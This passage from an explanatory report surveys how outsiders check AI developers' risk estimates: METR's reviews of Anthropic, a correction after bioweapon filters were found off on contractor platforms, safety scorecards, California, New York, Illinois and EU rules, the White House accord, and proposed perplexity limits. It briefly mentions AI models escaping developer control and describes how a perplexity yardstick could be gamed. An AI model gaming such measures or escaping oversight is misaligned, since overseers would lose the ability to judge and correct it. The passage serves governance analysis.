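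The redaction condition has a better rationale, because if a report contains everything important, any researcher can review it without an invitation. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. But the definition covers only what Anthropic removes from a report, and the survey questionnaire was never in the February report. According to METR, the section on automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, although the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence. Read literally, the condition would not have counted that evidence as missing.

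When a review is compulsory, the policy's terms are stronger than those METR worked under in April. Anthropic must share the report almost in full, withholding only what it has to for legal reasons, and must ask for public comments within 30 days. METR's April review took 52 days from the first confidential document to the final drafts. The reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the reviewer.

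The trust can also request a review when the two conditions don't hold. Anthropic gave it this power on April 29, 2026, two days after METR delivered its critical review. This is an improvement because the decision no longer depends on management's conclusion about the threshold. However, the trust may ask for a private review instead of a public one. According to Mowshowitz, it did not ask for any review of the August report, and he thought it should request one next time at the latest.

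METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, though no review was required. METR's doubts about the threshold did not change that, because only Anthropic's own conclusion can trigger the requirement. A simple fix would be to require a review whenever Anthropic cannot confidently rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Close cases, where a biased estimate matters most, would then get an outside check.

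At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report and can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm is supposed to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover the quality of the risk estimates.

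### A rating corrected in August

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on classifiers, automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not been running everywhere.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026, they did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs that would have recorded suspicious conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors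 could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

Anthropic had one of its models search the old conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, and almost all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from people it had asked to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that had no such explanation, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating for February from very low to low. It wrote that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and that finding one such gap made others more likely.

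This is a rare later correction in AI risk reporting, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. The correction was possible because the mistake was about whether the filters were on or off, and the old conversations still existed. There could be no comparable record of how fast Anthropic's research would have gone in February without AI.

Unlike a company that loses a transfer pricing dispute, Anthropic also owed nothing for having rated the risk too low for six months, though the disclosure may have hurt its reputation. The lack of a penalty may make honesty easier, since a company facing a large fine would have more reason to keep quiet, but it also gives developers little incentive to search more carefully before the first report.

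METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and an outside reviewer who did might well have missed the gap. Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms, so its account of its safeguards omitted them. Finding the problem would have required testing the filters on each route into the models, which is closer to an inspection than to a review of an argument.

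Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to the company's code, documents and internal messages. A company's own model is not really an outside reviewer, but this one had read more of the internal record than METR is known to have seen. Its review, which took 24 minutes, called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was unusually informative about the models' behaviour. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing them, citing a lack of time.

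### Scorecards

Other organisations grade companies using public information, so they don't need permission. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 assessed seven companies on 33 indicators, including their risk assessments, governance and openness, and a panel of outside experts gave the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from far more capable AI.

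*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only the written policies. Twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so even the leaders could have improved a great deal by learning from one another. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept.

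Scorecards make companies easy to compare, and a low score can identify a real gap, since nobody can hold a company to a limit it has never stated. But scorecards depend on what companies publish and on whether the graders find it. The institute had overlooked OpenAI's 2024 uplift trial, for example. A high score is also weak evidence that a company's estimates are accurate. A scorecard might reasonably give Anthropic credit for surveying its staff about automated research, but the graders could not have learned from the public report that the lowest answer was "<50%".

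## Good-faith rules and audit duties for AI, 2025-2026

Since 2026, some governments have been able, within limits, to fine AI developers for bad estimates. METR could criticise Anthropic's estimates but had no such power. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The companies still choose their own thresholds and methods, and the law addresses the quality of their estimates mainly by banning misleading statements.

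### What SB 53 bans

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two bans. A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Both bans exempt statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

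Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets its own baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount an answer that is also in a textbook, but not one that is available only from a rival's chatbot. This is stricter than the frameworks of Meta and Microsoft, which include rivals' models in the baseline. But the exclusion covers only information, so it is little help in judging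 a model that guides a novice through a failed experiment. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to a web page written with a chatbot.

Estimates of acceleration mostly fall outside the first ban, because doubling the pace of research isn't itself a catastrophe under the definition. The ban on misleading people about the framework might cover them. However, under Anthropic's policy, the acceleration threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been. The company could truthfully say it had made no such determination, even if it had relied on a badly wrong estimate.

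### Proving a counterfactual wrong

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives novices little more help with a biological weapon than the internet does, and later evidence suggests that the model helped them a great deal. To win, the Attorney General would have to establish that:

1. The statement was about catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or about compliance with the framework.
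2. It was false or misleading when the company made it. For a claim about uplift, this means showing what novices could have done without the model.
3. The error was material, meaning large enough to matter.
4. The exception doesn't apply, because the company was dishonest or its statement was unreasonable. Either is enough, since the exception requires both good faith and reasonableness.

SB 53 doesn't specify which side has to prove the fourth point. Courts often put that burden on the party relying on an exception, but the law is too new for a settled answer. Its whistleblower section does assign the burden of proving a counterfactual. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law has no similar rule for developers' risk estimates.

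The difficulty of the second point depends on the kind of statement.

| Simplified statement | Evidence that could show it was misleading |
|---|---|
| Our filters cover everyone who uses the model | Settings and logs |
| None of the staff we surveyed expected the model to replace a researcher | Questionnaires and follow-up messages |
| The model adds little to what novices can do with the internet | A controlled trial of the same model, if anybody ran one |
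| Our research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI | Internal documents that give a higher estimate |

The Attorney General might not need to prove the correct estimate. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a regulator could challenge the reasoning behind an estimate, as METR did in its reviews. A company that ran two trials and published only the reassuring one would risk liability even if nobody ever learned the true uplift. Running only one weak trial would probably be safe if the company described it accurately.

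There is a good case for the exception. Without it, a company in Anthropic's position could expose itself to a fine by revealing that its filters hadn't covered its contractors' platforms. The exception would make the dispute about whether it was reasonable not to have checked those platforms, which a court could decide from ordinary evidence. Its weakness is that it doesn't require the company to have recorded its reasoning at the time, whereas section 6662(e) of the US tax code makes records a condition of escaping the penalty.

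Lawmakers amended the bill to add the exception and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The penalty applies to each violation, so several misleading statements could cost more. But even a company with only $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than a single maximum fine. If an honest estimate would delay a release by a month, the fine alone is a weak deterrent, even if the company is sure to be caught.

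ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and doesn't require them to reduce a catastrophic risk once they find one. The first objection is correct. The second needs qualification, because a large developer must follow its own framework, which must cover how it reduces risks. The developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a vague one, so a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. A developer can also change a threshold as its models approach it, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

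Private plaintiffs can't collect the law's penalties, but they may still cite the law in other cases, such as a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the suit alleges a violation of California's computer-access law.

### New York drops its audit and Illinois requires one

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its section on frameworks and reports, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), has nearly the same bans as California's SB 53 and the same good-faith exception. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while SB 53 requires only that they describe their approach. A New York court might therefore be less tolerant of a vague framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according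 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act required an outside audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version doesn't. New York and California both require a developer's framework to cover its use of third parties to assess risks, but neither state requires the developer to hire any.

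Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the law as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws because of this requirement.

It is unclear whether the Illinois audit would cover developers' estimates themselves. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that lawmakers sent to the governor, calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with one section. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. If a developer promises in its framework to run an uplift trial before each release, the auditor would check that the trial took place and that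 the right people saw the result. The text doesn't instruct the auditor to decide whether the control group was suitable or the pass mark was too generous.

Two other passages could support a broader audit. The section that the auditor has to check also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who applied that section literally would have to ask whether the company's published estimates were misleading and, if so, whether they were still reasonable. The law also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, if one exists, but that rule must require audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least as strict as Illinois's. This wording suggests that the drafters thought the Illinois audit already covered the assessment. On the plainest reading, though, the auditor checks only whether the company followed its procedures, so a company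 could pass with a poor estimate if it had followed them.

The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois did not adopt random assignment of auditors or central payment, two of the changes that researchers tried in Gujarat. It requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, so developers could have few firms to choose from at first.

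Auditors have better access than METR had. They can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General also receives the redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

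### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union regulates the estimate in more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons and loss of control. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

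Under the safety and security chapter, developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Developers must use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's full ability, with at least as much effort as realistic attackers would use. Developers' limits must also include a margin of safety. The American laws have no comparable rules on testing effort.

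One of the systemic risks listed in the Code is that a model will significantly lower the barriers to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, but developers can still choose which year's tools to use as the baseline.

The developer sends its estimates to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, in a model report. In this report, the developer must justify its decision to go ahead and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, it might argue that the model is safe because novices can't get past a certain laboratory step. If a later trial showed that they could, the developer would have to revisit its argument. The public may see only a summary, and the developer doesn't have to publish one unless this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

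Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They appoint the evaluators themselves. Unlike a compliance auditor, an outside evaluator produces new evidence about what the model can do, which directly helps show whether the developer's estimate is sound. A developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified can go without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

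A developer can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed the Code's full assessment. The developer must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different dangers, score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, or have any other known difference likely to raise the risk.

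This exemption is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model, where a full evaluation would probably reveal little. But the exemption still depends on the developer's judgment that the two models are alike, and a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment.

The Code permits comparisons with rivals' models in two places. A developer can use a rival's model as the safe reference for skipping evaluators, but only if that model is acceptably safe and the developer knows enough about it, which in practice will usually mean that its parameters are public. The Code also exempts a model from the security rules against theft if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, which is a marginal risk argument. But the Code has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards in response to a rival.

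The AI Act gives these rules more force than the Code's voluntary status suggests. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest and careful estimate that turns out wrong should not lead to a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, instead of relying on the developer's paperwork.

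### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls over their models, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review the results. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

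The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date.

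A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore help design a company's controls and then certify that they work, and two companies that make the same promise could get audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from formal standards, but the accord does leave these questions open.

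The accord's audit, like the Illinois one, mainly covers controls. An auditor could confirm that a company measures its models' abilities on schedule and reports the results to the board, but not check whether those results justify the company's conclusions about risk.

| | What outsiders must check | Who chooses them | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | No one required | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
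| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | No one required | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls, and arguably risk statements | Developer | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code and AI Act | What the model can do, with exemptions | Developer | Summaries, where necessary | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
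| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Developer | No deadline for publishing audit results | None |

The accord could still do some good. Nvidia and Meta have promised a form of outside assessment that most American law doesn't require, and a company that hires no auditor by the deadline will have broken a public promise. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

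### Perplexity as a yardstick

All these rules require someone to judge how dangerous a model is. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested basing the limits on a measurement called perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

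Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

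A perplexity limit is appealing because nobody has to imagine a world without the model to apply it. A tester needs only the model and some text it hasn't seen. Perplexity also tends to fall predictably as companies use more computing power, so a developer could estimate before training whether a model would pass the limit. And a fixed number would be harder to reinterpret than a threshold that counts as crossed only when the company decides it has been.

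Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

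Kaplan's first objection is strong. Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on Anthropic's software speed-up test with an experimental set-up as with the standard one, though the model and therefore its perplexity were the same. Reinforcement learning can likewise make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable with more reinforcement learning.

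A company could also game perplexity without much difficulty. Models predict pieces of words, and companies divide words differently. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a whole passage, but one reads it as 100 pieces and the other as 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4. Testers can fix this by measuring per letter. It is harder to prevent a company from making its model look less certain than it is. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9, a small change to its output could lower this to 0.6. Perplexity on that word would rise from 1.1 to 1.7, but the model would still choose it.

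Perplexity also has no obvious human level. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, though those models were far worse than people at most other tasks. If the limits depend on how far AI exceeds human ability, someone has to decide which perplexity corresponds to which level of ability.

A flawed measure could still work as a trigger. If every company had to stop for an outside review when its model reached an agreed perplexity, none could avoid the review by concluding that its own model was below a threshold. Companies would also need other tests, because the perplexity limit would miss models that became dangerous through reinforcement learning. To continue past the limit, a company would have to argue that its safeguards were adequate, which would again require an estimate of the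 risk.
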